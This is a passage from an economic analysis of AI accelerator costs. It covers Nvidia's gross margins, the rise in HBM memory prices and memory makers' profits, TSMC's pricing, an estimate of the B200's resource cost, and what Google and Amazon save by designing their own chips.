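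Nvidia's boards and trays contain cables, cooling parts and other bought-in components, and Epoch AI expects their margins to be lower than those on the GPUs. If Nvidia earned 82% on GPUs and 50% on other hardware, and GPUs made up about 83% of data-centre revenue, its data-centre margin would be 76.7%. Nvidia does not publish this split, so the example shows only that the 82% GPU margin and the 76.7% data-centre margin can both be right.

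Patel and Wong estimated that Nvidia made a gross profit of almost $190,000 on each $270,000 DGX H100 server, before research and other operating expenses. That implies a production cost of about $80,000 and a gross margin of about 70%. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, put the margin on the H100 GPU alone above 85%.

The estimates of an 85% margin on the chip and a 70% margin on the server are consistent. If an H100 cost $3,320, as Raymond James estimated, a margin of 85% means a price of about $22,100. Eight of them would account for $177,000 of the server's price and $26,600 of its cost. The remaining hardware would sell for $93,000 and cost $53,400, a margin of a little over 40%. This division is partly arbitrary because Nvidia sold the server at a single price.

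Nvidia's sales are now shifting to Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia expected Vera Rubin racks to bring in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. The margin on a Rubin GPU depends heavily on how Nvidia charges for memory. Bernstein lists the HBM separately from the $55,000 GPU and expects Nvidia to pass higher memory prices on to customers. With HBM4 at about $17 per gigabyte, the GPU and its memory would sell for about $59,800 and cost around $9,500 to make, a margin of 84%. At $53 per gigabyte, they would sell for $70,100 and cost $22,400, a margin of 68%, but Nvidia's gross profit per GPU would fall by only 5%, from about $50,300 to $47,800.

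### Why buyers accept the price

A buyer of accelerators cares about the cost of finished work, and the accelerator is only one part of that cost. Suppose that Nvidia's chip does v times as much work as a rival's, that the rival's chip costs R, and that each chip needs K of other spending on servers, power and buildings. The two are equally good value when Nvidia's price P is

P = v × (R + K) − K

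If a rival charges $20,000 for a chip, other spending is $30,000 per chip and Nvidia's chip is 50% faster, a buyer can pay Nvidia up to $45,000 and still get as much performance per dollar. That price is 125% higher than the rival's because a faster chip also reduces the other spending needed for the same amount of work. Even if the rival gave its chip away, Nvidia could charge up to $15,000.

Patel and Nishball use the same logic to compare two Nvidia products. Over its lifetime, a GPU in a GB200 rack costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying.

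Comparisons with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, suggest Nvidia has a real advantage, but not on every task. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, which uses market prices from July 2026, AMD's MI355X cost 138% more than the B200 for the same work on long tasks with many steps. These prices already include Nvidia's margin, so the total cost of using a B200 could have more than doubled before AMD became the cheaper choice. But Nvidia's B300 also cost 47% more than the B200 on the same test. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which used shorter inputs and a high target speed, the B300 was 34% cheaper than the B200, and the AMD chip could not reach the target speed. A chip's ranking depends on the model, the software and the speed the customer wants.

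Nvidia's own claims vary even more. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's July statement that a Vera Rubin rack produces tokens, the units of text that a model processes, at about a tenth of the GB200's cost. A month later, the Nvidia blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gave a cost per token 35 times lower than the GB300's. The GB300 is newer than the GB200, so the second gain should be smaller. It is larger, presumably because Nvidia measured a different kind of work, agentic coding. Neither number is a good guide to what an average buyer saves.

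Both announcements also stress output per megawatt. This matters to buyers who can afford more GPUs but lack the electricity to run them, because a more efficient rack lets them earn more from the same power connection. Such buyers may reasonably pay more per unit of computing power.

Networking is part of the performance advantage. The largest models have to run across many GPUs, which spend time waiting for data from each other. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* found that this waiting limited the performance of eight-GPU systems from both Nvidia and AMD on the model DeepSeek-R1. The GB200 rack, which closely connects 72 GPUs, had up to 28 times the performance of the AMD system at nearly twice the hourly price per GPU. Its cost per token was as little as one-fifteenth of the AMD system's. These figures are a best case for the rack; in SemiAnalysis's test with short inputs and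 a high target speed, the same kind of rack was 175% more expensive than ordinary B200s.

Software gives buyers a further reason to stay with Nvidia. Patel and Nishball found that new versions of Nvidia's software raised the speed of one training benchmark on H100s by 57% between January and December 2024. With a less precise number format, the gain was 34%, which cut the training cost from 72 cents to 54 cents per million tokens. A buyer who expects such improvements can justify paying more for the chip upfront. Moving to a rival also means rewriting and retesting code, and the rival's discount has to cover that cost.

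Nvidia needs time to build this advantage for each new product. In August 2025, according to Patel and Nishball, nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the connections inside the rack were unreliable. Developers were still training their best models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs, so at least one rival's chips were already good enough for the most demanding work.

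A rival with an equally good chip would still need memory and packaging. Patel and colleagues reported in March 2024 that Nvidia had already bought all the 36-gigabyte HBM stacks that SK Hynix and Micron planned to start mass-producing in early 2025. Nvidia also has well over half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Customers who cannot get enough accelerators elsewhere have little bargaining power.

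It is hard to tell how much of the margin comes from this shortage and how much from a better product. In October 2025, when rental prices for one-year H100 contracts were at their low, Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter was 73.4%. A year later, after a severe shortage of rental capacity, it was 74.8%. If the margin depended mainly on the rental market, it should have changed more. However, HBM and packaging were in short supply the whole time, so scarcity could still account for a large part of the margin.

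The buyers' own revenue may eventually limit what they can pay. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the economics of selling AI are getting worse. The two prices alone don't show this, because newer hardware and better software produce more tokens per GPU-hour. If a GPU's output triples while the token price halves, its hourly revenue rises by half. But Phillips also reports that growth in business spending on AI has slowed sharply, which would weaken demand for GPUs if it continued.

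### Is the margin a return on research?

Nvidia's defenders can object that comparing price with manufacturing cost leaves out decades of risky investment. The company spent heavily on GPUs and their software long before AI developers wanted them in large numbers. Investors would not take such risks if they expected even a successful product to sell for close to its manufacturing cost.

This is a good argument for a high margin, but it doesn't easily explain one this high. Nvidia now earns more operating income in one quarter than the $76.7 billion it has spent on research since 1993, though investors also deserve a return for waiting and for the risk of failure. If Nvidia had spent all of that money ten years ago and investors required 20% a year, both generous assumptions, they would now be owed about $475 billion. Nvidia earns that much in roughly a year and a half at its current rate,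 and its profits over the past decade have already paid for part of it. A larger reward would be justified if the chance of success had been much lower at the start, but nobody can measure that chance now.

Nvidia could fund its current research at much lower prices. For each $100 of revenue, it spends a total of about $33 on production and operating expenses, including research. If it sold the same number of units for $41 instead of $100, it could cover these expenses and still have an operating margin of 20% and a gross margin of 39%.

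## How much of Nvidia's cost is its suppliers' profit?

Nvidia spends about $25 on production for every $100 of revenue, and most of that money goes to companies with high margins of their own. By a rough calculation, suppliers' gross profit makes up $3,600 of the $6,300 manufacturing cost of a B200 built at 2025 prices, or 57%. Memory makers collect about three-fifths of that profit. At the memory prices analysts expect in new contracts, suppliers' gross profit would exceed 80% of the manufacturing cost.

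### Why memory takes a growing share

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $22 billion on accelerator components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The share spent on packaging fell from 19% to 15%, the share spent on boards and other parts fell from 15% to about 10%, and the share spent on logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%.

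If all the component costs were at their least favourable extremes, memory's share could have been anywhere from 42% to 62% at the start and from 54% to 73% at the end. The ranges overlap, but an error in the HBM price would usually push both shares in the same direction, so the increase is more certain than either share.

Memory's share can grow because each chip carries more memory or because each gigabyte costs more. So far the first effect has been much larger. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a B300 has 288 GB. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), a market research firm's forecast, puts the launch premium of HBM3E, the type in the B300, at about 20%. At that premium, if HBM3E costs $15 per gigabyte, the H100's older HBM3 would cost $12.50. The memory would then cost $1,000 in an H100 and $4,320 in a B300.

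| Source of the increase | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More memory at the old price | 208 GB × $12.50 | $2,600 |
| Higher price on the original memory | 80 GB × $2.50 | $200 |
| Higher price on the additional memory | 208 GB × $2.50 | $520 |
| Total | | $3,320 |

The additional memory explains 78% of the increase even if the whole last row counts as a price effect.

Epoch AI also uses one HBM price for each generation of memory, so its 63% does not reflect any increase in the price of HBM3E during 2025. Blackwell's packaging fails more often than Hopper's, which wastes more memory, and Nvidia was building up a stock of HBM. Both raised memory's share. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, about $1 billion of the HBM that Nvidia bought in the last quarter of 2025 was still in its raw materials at the end of January. Without that purchase, memory's share would have been about 61%.

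Later figures also mix quantity and price. The 435% increase in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* is in the memory bill for a whole rack, and each Vera processor has about three times as much memory as the Grace processor it replaces. The price per gigabyte therefore rose by much less than 435%.

### What HBM costs in 2026

Memory prices in general began rising sharply in the second half of 2025. Nishball, Patel and Cheang put the increase at sixfold in the year to May 2026 (*AI Value Capture*, 2026). HBM prices rose much less at first because the three makers negotiate them once a year, so they did not follow the quarterly increases in ordinary memory (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026).

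Contract prices for HBM in 2026 are private, but they were probably near $20 per gigabyte. In May 2025, TrendForce forecast that HBM4 would cost over 30% more than HBM3E, which implies at least $19.50 if HBM3E cost $15. That forecast is only a rough guide because it predates the shortage. Digital Citizen's breakdown of the Rubin board implies about $17.

Ordinary memory can now cost more than that. An eight-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip averaged $26 in September 2026, twice its price in March, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*. DDR4 is an old type of PC memory, so its price may not be typical. TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3E had previously cost four to five times as much per unit of memory as the newer DDR5 used in servers, and expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026.

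This is a problem for HBM buyers because HBM uses up more factory capacity. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22% of the three makers' memory wafers by the end of 2026 but to provide only 9% of the bits. A gigabyte of HBM therefore uses about 2.9 times as much wafer as a gigabyte of other memory:

(22 / 9) / (78 / 91) ≈ 2.9

A memory maker would need to charge roughly 2.9 times as much per gigabyte for HBM as for ordinary memory to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking the chips. TrendForce calculates that HBM fell behind a common server module in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026, and that it became less profitable too.

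That strengthened memory makers' position in the negotiations for 2027, since they could threaten to make other products instead. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise severalfold. Bernstein forecasts $53 per gigabyte, which is high compared with past HBM prices. But at that price, a wafer of HBM would bring in the same revenue as a wafer of ordinary memory sold at about $18 per gigabyte, which is less than the price of DDR4 in September.

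High prices and scarcity also affect how much memory designers use. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) describes reports that Nvidia is replacing some 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones. SK Hynix's management said that stacks with fewer layers let customers build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. If this becomes common, the memory in each accelerator could shrink while the price per gigabyte rises, the reverse of what happened up to 2025.

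### How much the memory makers earn

The three HBM makers now have higher operating margins than Nvidia. The table converts the Korean companies' results into dollars using exchange rates from press reports.

| Seller | Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July–September 2026 | $79 billion | $63 billion | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | July–September 2026 | $110 billion | $80 billion | 72% |
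| Micron | June–early September 2026 | $54 billion | $44 billion | 81% |
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | $116 billion | $78 billion | 67% |

The SK Hynix results come from Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and Samsung's from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Samsung's margin looks lower partly because the division also makes chips for other companies and designs some of its own. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Analysts quoted by 권 expected the other businesses to lose about 1 trillion won, which would put the operating margin on memory at about 76%.

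Micron also reports a gross margin of 87% (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026) and expects about 86% in the following quarter. A year earlier, its operating margin was only 32% (박, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, 2026).

Almost all of the additional revenue has been profit. In the third quarter of 2025, SK hynix (2025) had revenue of 24.4 trillion won and an operating margin of 47%. A year later, revenue was 80 trillion won higher and operating profit was 72 trillion won higher, so profit made up 90% of the increase. Its total costs rose by 63%, while its revenue more than quadrupled. Micron's costs rose by 37%, while its revenue nearly quintupled. The memory makers did ship more products, and more advanced ones, but their revenue could not have grown so much faster than their costs without very large price increases.

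Most of this profit did not come from accelerators. The memory makers sell far more ordinary memory than HBM, and in 2026 they earned a higher margin on it. Micron's 87% margin is therefore too high an estimate for HBM under the 2026 contracts. The difference in margin should narrow in 2027, because Micron has agreed on terms for most of that year's HBM output at higher prices.

### How the shortage reached Nvidia

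Nvidia had a gross margin of 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, chief financial officer Colette Kress forecast 74% for the October quarter and a low of 71% to 72% for the January quarter. She forecast 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, which begins around the start of February 2027.

Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory", saying that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. The partial recovery in fiscal 2028 depends on price increases that Nvidia has already arranged with its customers, which take effect in the first quarter of that year.

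Little of the decline has appeared so far. The October quarter's margin was 74.8%, higher than a year earlier and slightly above Nvidia's forecast range of 73.5% to 74.5%. Inventory may explain some of the delay. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, more than the $24 billion it had spent on production that quarter, and it presumably bought some of the memory in that inventory at older prices.

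The forecast does not mean that Nvidia will earn less on each unit in fiscal 2028. Suppose that a product sold for $100 at the old 75% margin and that its price stays the same until the new increases take effect:

| | July 2026 quarter | January 2027 quarter | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $100.00 | $103.60 |
| Production cost | $25.00 | $28.50 | $28.50 |
| Gross profit | $75.00 | $71.50 | $75.10 |
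| Gross margin | 75% | 71.5% | 72.5% |

A price increase of less than 4% restores the old profit in dollars, even though the margin recovers by only one percentage point. Kress expects memory to become more expensive again, so the real price increase is probably larger. If the production cost reached $35, a margin of 72.5% would mean a price of $127 and a gross profit of $92. Nvidia would then earn more per unit than before the shortage, but at a lower percentage margin. This example assumes an unchanged product mix, although Nvidia is moving from Blackwell to Rubin.

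Investors had reason not to worry much. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which would raise gross profit by roughly two-thirds at the forecast margins. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the margin forecast the only blemish in the results and raised its estimate of Nvidia's value. Morningstar expects revenue of close to $700 billion, so a gross margin of 72.5% instead of 75% would reduce gross profit by about $17 billion over the year. SK Hynix alone made $63 billion of operating profit in one quarter, so the profit moving from Nvidia to the memory makers is a small part of what they have gained.

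Nvidia can also sell memory at less than its usual margin. In a GB300 rack, the processor's memory is soldered to the board, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia earned a gross margin of about 75% on it. In a Vera Rubin rack, that memory comes in removable modules that Nvidia can price separately, and they consider a 60% margin reasonable. If the memory costs Nvidia $10 per gigabyte, the lower margin reduces the price from $40 to $25. Nvidia would still make $15 per gigabyte, but selling more of this memory would lower its average margin.

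A few months before the August call, Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia was charging too little. They estimated that Nvidia could raise the price of a Vera Rubin system by about 40% and still lower the cost of computing by more than the usual improvement between generations. They suggest that Nvidia held back to avoid the attention of competition regulators and to give customers less reason to develop other chips. The later price increases fit their view that Nvidia had room to charge more, though Kress did not say how large the increases are.

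### TSMC has more pricing power than it uses

TSMC's gross margin was about 60% in 2025. That is high for a manufacturer but well below Nvidia's, even though almost all leading accelerators depend on TSMC for their dies and packaging.

The price of TSMC's 3 nm wafers shows little sign of a shortage in 2025. Epoch AI gives TSMC's quarterly revenue from these wafers, along with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many TSMC shipped. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about $22,700 per wafer in the first quarter of 2025 and $20,800 in the fourth. The shipment estimates are too rough to prove that the price fell, but a large increase should have been visible.

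Nishball and colleagues found the same restraint in May 2026. They described TSMC's prices as relatively stable, even though they expected its 3 nm factories to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. They call this restraint a strategic error. They say TSMC tries to protect its profits in bad years, accepts smaller gains in good ones, and wants to avoid angering customers and regulators. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more. Nishball and colleagues think he meant it, because Nvidia could afford higher prices more easily than its competitors.

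Suppliers could charge Nvidia much more for the B200 and still leave it a large margin. If TSMC doubled the price of the logic wafer from $17,000 to $34,000, each good module would cost Nvidia about $1,140 more, including dies lost in failed packages. At a sale price of $35,000, Nvidia's chip-level margin would fall from 82% to 79%. Doubling the packaging price as well would lower the margin to about 75%, leaving Nvidia more than $26,000 on each B200.

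TSMC could not easily charge everyone so much. It also makes leading-edge wafers for phones and PCs, whose makers have smaller margins to absorb an increase. If TSMC raised prices only for accelerator designers, they would have a reason to help Samsung or Intel become serious alternatives. Developing those alternatives would take years, so the threat matters most to a company that plans to stay in business for decades and has factories to keep full.

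TSMC would find it easier to raise prices on packaging than on wafers, since accelerators use most of the packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates the price of a packaging wafer at $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for Blackwell's CoWoS-L, but CoWoS-L is more complicated, so the difference is not evidence of scarcity pricing. Epoch AI also uses the same two prices throughout 2024 and 2025, so packaging's falling share of component costs does not prove that TSMC held prices down. TSMC does not publish a separate margin for packaging, which makes its pricing power there harder to judge than in wafers.

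ASML, one step further up the supply chain, had a gross margin of about 53% in 2025. It has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet scanners, while three companies compete in HBM and ordinary memory, yet the memory makers' margins are far higher. In a shortage, margins therefore depend less on the number of competitors than on how fast sellers can raise prices and whether they choose to. Memory makers reprice ordinary memory every quarter, and in 2026 they charged almost as much as buyers would pay.

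The memory makers' margins are also less likely to last. Memory prices have fallen sharply in past gluts, which is one reason the makers are now selling more under long contracts. SK Hynix's agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep the price within a set range. The company expects the shortage to continue through 2030, but it has an interest in saying so while it negotiates.

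### Why depreciation counts as a cost

A chip factory pays for most of its equipment before it sells any wafers, and accountants spread that spending over several years as depreciation. Foundries count depreciation as a production cost, so a gross margin of 60% already accounts for the cost of the machines.

A hypothetical factory has $12 billion of equipment, which it depreciates over five years. If it makes 60,000 wafers a month, it makes 3.6 million over the five years, and depreciation comes to $3,333 per wafer. That depreciation is part of the cost of supplying accelerators year after year, just as chemicals and electricity are, because a company that never expected to recover it would not have built the factory. It can be left out when calculating the cost of making one more wafer, since that does not increase the equipment bill.

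Depreciation per wafer depends on how busy the factory is. At 80% of full output, the same factory has $4,167 of depreciation per wafer. If wafers sell for $17,000 and other production costs are $3,500 per wafer, its gross margin is 55% at 80% output and 60% at full output. An AI boom can therefore raise a foundry's margin by several percentage points by filling its factories, even if prices don't rise.

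On top of depreciation, investors need a return on the money tied up in the factory. A 10% return on the average of $6 billion still to be recovered is $600 million a year, or $833 per wafer. Company accounts treat this return as profit, although no one would finance a factory without it.

### How the markups compound

When a supplier raises its price, the effect on buyers depends on how Nvidia sets its own prices. If the price of HBM rose from $15 to $20 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost $1,200 more to make, including wasted memory. Buyers would pay $1,200 more if Nvidia passed on only the increase, but about $6,700 more if it kept its gross margin at 82%.

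Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is closer to the first rule than the second, because Nvidia expects a lower percentage margin as costs rise. Nvidia also says its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in cost, which suggests it does not apply a fixed multiple. Multiplying markups shows how a price divides up at one moment, but it is a poor way to predict how the price would change if a supplier's margin changed.

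In theory, two layers of market power can also be worse for buyers than one, a problem economists call double marginalisation. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. A single company that controlled every step would earn the most by charging $60 and selling 40 units, for a profit of $1,600. If a supplier and a designer each set their own price instead, the supplier does best by charging the designer $60, and the designer then does best by charging buyers $80. They sell only 20 units and make a combined profit of $1,200, so a lower price would benefit both the buyers and the two companies.

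In the example, factories can make more units at the same cost. If they can make only 20, the price is $80 whether one company or two control production, because buyers want exactly 20 at that price. The supplier's margin then affects only how the two companies share the money. HBM is in short supply now. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, so a cheaper contract would mostly shift profit to Nvidia. Double marginalisation would matter more once memory factories had spare capacity.

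### The resource cost of a B200

Removing each supplier's gross margin from the B200's parts gives an estimate of resource cost:

resource cost = sum of component cost × (1 − supplier's gross margin)

The margins should come from the same period as the prices, so TSMC's 2025 margin of 60% fits Epoch AI's component prices. The 60% for HBM is an assumption. SK Hynix's operating margin was 47% in late 2025, so its gross margin was higher, and HBM was then more profitable than ordinary memory because it sold for four to five times as much per gigabyte but used about 2.5 times as much wafer area. The 25% for the board and assembly is a guess that combines low margins in contract manufacturing with higher ones in power chips.

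The next table includes parts lost in failed packages, at a packaging yield of 80%.

| Component | What Nvidia pays | Supplier's gross margin | Supplier's gross profit | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $1,140 | 60% | $685 | $455 |
| HBM | $3,600 | 60% | $2,160 | $1,440 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 60% | $660 | $440 |
| Board, power parts, assembly, testing | $500 | 25% | $125 | $375 |
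| Total | $6,340 | 57% | $3,630 | $2,710 |

At a sale price of $35,000, the buyer pays almost 13 times the resource cost. Most of that markup is Nvidia's gross profit of about $28,700, which is eight times its suppliers' combined gross profit. If the suppliers gave up all their gross profit and Nvidia passed on the full saving, the price would fall by only 10%.

The resource cost depends most on the HBM margin. It is $3,070 if that margin is 50% and $2,350 if it is 70%. TSMC's margin matters less. If it were 70% instead of 60%, the resource cost would fall by $220.

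Combining the new memory price with the memory makers' new margins would understate HBM's resource cost for 2026, because those margins are earned mostly on ordinary memory, while HBM is sold under older, cheaper contracts. At $20 per gigabyte and Micron's gross margin of 87%, HBM would have a resource cost of just $2.60 per gigabyte, compared with $6 in the 2025 calculation. The estimate for the whole module would fall to about $1,900, even though a shortage does not make memory cheaper to manufacture.

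It makes more sense to keep the production cost at $6 per gigabyte and let the margin change with the price:

| HBM price per gigabyte | $15 | $20 | $53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM gross margin | 60% | 70% | 89% |
| Manufacturing cost of a B200 | $6,340 | $7,540 | $15,460 |
| Resource cost | $2,710 | $2,710 | $2,710 |
| Suppliers' gross profit | $3,630 | $4,830 | $12,750 |
| Suppliers' share of manufacturing cost | 57% | 64% | 82% |

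The middle column is a reasonable guess for memory under 2026 contracts, and the last column uses Bernstein's forecast for HBM4 in 2027, although the B200 uses HBM3E. If HBM costs $6 per gigabyte to produce, it would earn Micron's company-wide margin of 87% at a price of about $46 per gigabyte. This price lies between the $43 implied by GF Securities' figures and Bernstein's $53, and it fits Micron's expectation that the margin on HBM will move closer to the margin on ordinary memory. The agreement is encouraging, but if the true production cost were $4 or $9, the price would fall outside the range of $43 to $53.

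The $2,710 is probably too low because it treats all of the suppliers' gross profit as unnecessary. Memory makers and TSMC have to pay for sales, administration and the engineers who develop the next process. Using operating margins instead of gross margins keeps these expenses in the estimate. With operating margins of 47% for memory, 50% for TSMC and an assumed 15% for the remaining parts, the estimate rises to about $3,450. This still excludes the return investors require on the factories. TSMC may also earn a lower margin on packaging than on wafers, in which case the table removes too much profit from the packaging row.

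The $2,710 is too high in one respect, because it still includes the profits of equipment makers such as ASML. If equipment makes up half of the production cost of dies, memory and packaging, and equipment makers have a gross margin of 50%, removing their profit lowers the B200's resource cost by another $580, to about $2,130. ASML would receive only part of that $580, because chip factories also buy machines from many other companies.

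The $2,710 is therefore a rough lower bound on what it costs to keep making B200s. It is a strict one only if the expenses wrongly excluded from it exceed the equipment makers' profit still included, which they probably do. The suppliers' operating expenses alone add about $740, before any return on capital. That would bring the suppliers' spending per B200, including research, to $3,450, about a tenth of a $35,000 sale price.

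## How much do Google and Amazon save by designing their own chips?

Running Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, costs Google about 40% less per hour than running a B200 would, based on SemiAnalysis estimates. No comparable figure is public for Trainium, Amazon's accelerator.

Google's and Amazon's own chips offer a partial test of what computing would cost without Nvidia's margin. The test is partial because both companies still pay TSMC, memory makers and design partners, and must cover design and software costs that Nvidia spreads over many more customers.

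### Where the money for a TPU goes

Google designs Ironwood with Broadcom and buys the chips through it. Broadcom's price covers TSMC's wafers and packaging, the HBM and Broadcom's profit. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) describe this profit as hefty but much smaller than Nvidia's, since Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches and cables around its GPUs.

Broadcom's chip business had a gross margin of about 67% and an operating margin of 61% in the quarter to August 2, 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The chief financial officer first gave the gross margin as 76%, then corrected it. The corrected figure is consistent with Broadcom's overall gross margin of 75%, which also includes software at 94%.

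Broadcom's gross margin on custom accelerators is probably below its chip division's average of 67%. Accelerators brought in about $12.2 billion of the division's $20.8 billion in revenue, and Broadcom says their growing memory content is diluting its margin. If the division's other chips have margins of 70% to 80%, accelerators have margins of 58% to 65%. The change from the previous quarter gives a similar estimate. Broadcom (2026) reported $5.1 billion more gross profit, excluding share-based pay and acquisition costs. Software accounts for roughly $1.5 billion of this, leaving about $3.6 billion on $5.9 billion of additional AI chip revenue, or about 60%.

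Ironwood has two compute dies and 192 GB of HBM3E, like the B200. If it also costs about $6,400 to build, Broadcom would charge $16,000 for it at a 60% margin, while a B200 sells for around $35,000.

The price of finished TPU racks is consistent with this. Broadcom is selling 400,000 Ironwood chips in complete racks to the AI developer Anthropic. Patel and colleagues value the chips at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, which is 42% less than the $43,100 per GPU that a large cloud company paid for a GB200 rack.

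Google has also hired MediaTek to work on a version of its eighth-generation TPU. A second partner should help Google bargain with Broadcom, but changing partners can cause delays. Broadcom says it is already shipping its version, while MediaTek's, which was started earlier, is not yet shipping.

### Amazon keeps more of the work in-house

Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, does the first part of Trainium3's design. Alchip, a design-services company, turns that design into a physical layout and designs the package. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Synopsys licenses one of the chip's data connections to Amazon, TSMC makes the dies, and SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory.

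Trainium3 comes in two versions. Alchip buys the components from TSMC for one, and Annapurna, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, buys them for the other, which makes up most of the volume. Buying the components itself should save Amazon money because Alchip can then charge for its design work without adding a markup to every wafer. Neither Alchip nor Marvell, which designed Trainium2, publishes its margin on Trainium, but Patel and colleagues say design partners make much less profit on these projects than Broadcom makes on its projects.

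The cheaper arrangement has had problems. Marvell took too long to develop Trainium2 and struggled with the wiring layer in the chip's package, so Alchip had to help. Marvell then lost the contract for Trainium3.

### An early attempt to price the TPU

Before Google sold TPUs to other companies, researchers had no purchase price for them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculated a low and a high price to estimate what Google had spent on training.

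The low value started from the estimated cost of building an H100 server, $8,665 per GPU. This was multiplied by the TPU's performance relative to an H100, adjusted for the TPU's earlier release date because older chips deliver less performance per dollar, and divided by 1.64 to remove the cost of the rest of the server. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, the result was $2,203. The high value was the price of a GPU with the same performance, $12,119.

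The low value leaves out Broadcom's profit and Google's research, and the high value includes a GPU seller's full markup. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two values (the square root of their product), which was about $5,200. Their estimates for all four early TPU generations were between $5,000 and $5,500.

This middle estimate is reasonable. If Broadcom had earned a 60% margin on a chip that cost $2,203 to make, Google would have paid about $5,500. But Broadcom's margin in 2021 may have been different. The method also assumes that manufacturing cost rises in proportion to performance, when it depends on the dies, memory and packaging. Cottier and colleagues thought the true cost of TPU hardware could be between a fifth of and four times their estimate.

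### What an hour of TPU time costs

Newer estimates cover the total cost of ownership (TCO), which includes the chip, the rest of the system, electricity and the data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates Google's own cost from the cost to an outside customer, which includes the seller's margin. It estimates Google's cost for Ironwood at $1.03 per chip-hour.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives benchmark results that imply the corresponding costs for Nvidia's GPUs. In one test, an Ironwood chip processed 5% more tokens per second than a B200 and, at $1.03 an hour, 77% more tokens per dollar. The B200 must therefore have cost 1.77 / 1.05 ≈ 1.68 times as much per hour, or $1.73. The same calculation gives $2.26 an hour for a B300 and $1.21 for an Ironwood chip bought by an outside company.

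In an earlier estimate, from November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic rents Ironwood from Google for $1.60 an hour, about 30% below the cost of a GB200. They put Google's own cost at 44% below the GB200's.

| SemiAnalysis estimate | Google's own cost | Outside customer's cost | Nvidia systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.28 | $1.60 (rented) | GB200 $2.29, GB300 $2.71 |
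| September 2026 | $1.03 | $1.21 (bought) | B200 $1.73, B300 $2.26 |

Both estimates put Google's savings at 40% to 45% compared with Nvidia systems that have the same amount of memory, but they come from the same research firm, so they are not independent. They also use different assumptions and compare different Nvidia systems, so the difference between the rows does not show that TPUs became cheaper over those ten months.

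In the newer estimate, Google saves 70 cents an hour compared with a B200. That is nearly as much as a buyer would save if Nvidia sold the B200 at its manufacturing cost instead of $35,000, which would lower the GPU's cost by 82 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. Part of Google's saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margins on other equipment, which helps offset what Google pays Broadcom.

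Outside customers get part of the saving. In the November 2025 estimate, Google spends $1.01 an hour less on an Ironwood chip than it would on a GB200. When Google rents the chip to Anthropic for $1.60 an hour, it keeps 32 cents of the saving and Anthropic gets the other 69 cents.

Broadcom chief executive Hock Tan claims that a custom accelerator costs less than half as much as a GPU. This roughly matches Google's 54% saving over the B300, but it overstates the saving over the B200 and the saving for a company that buys TPUs from someone else.

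### The cost of useful work

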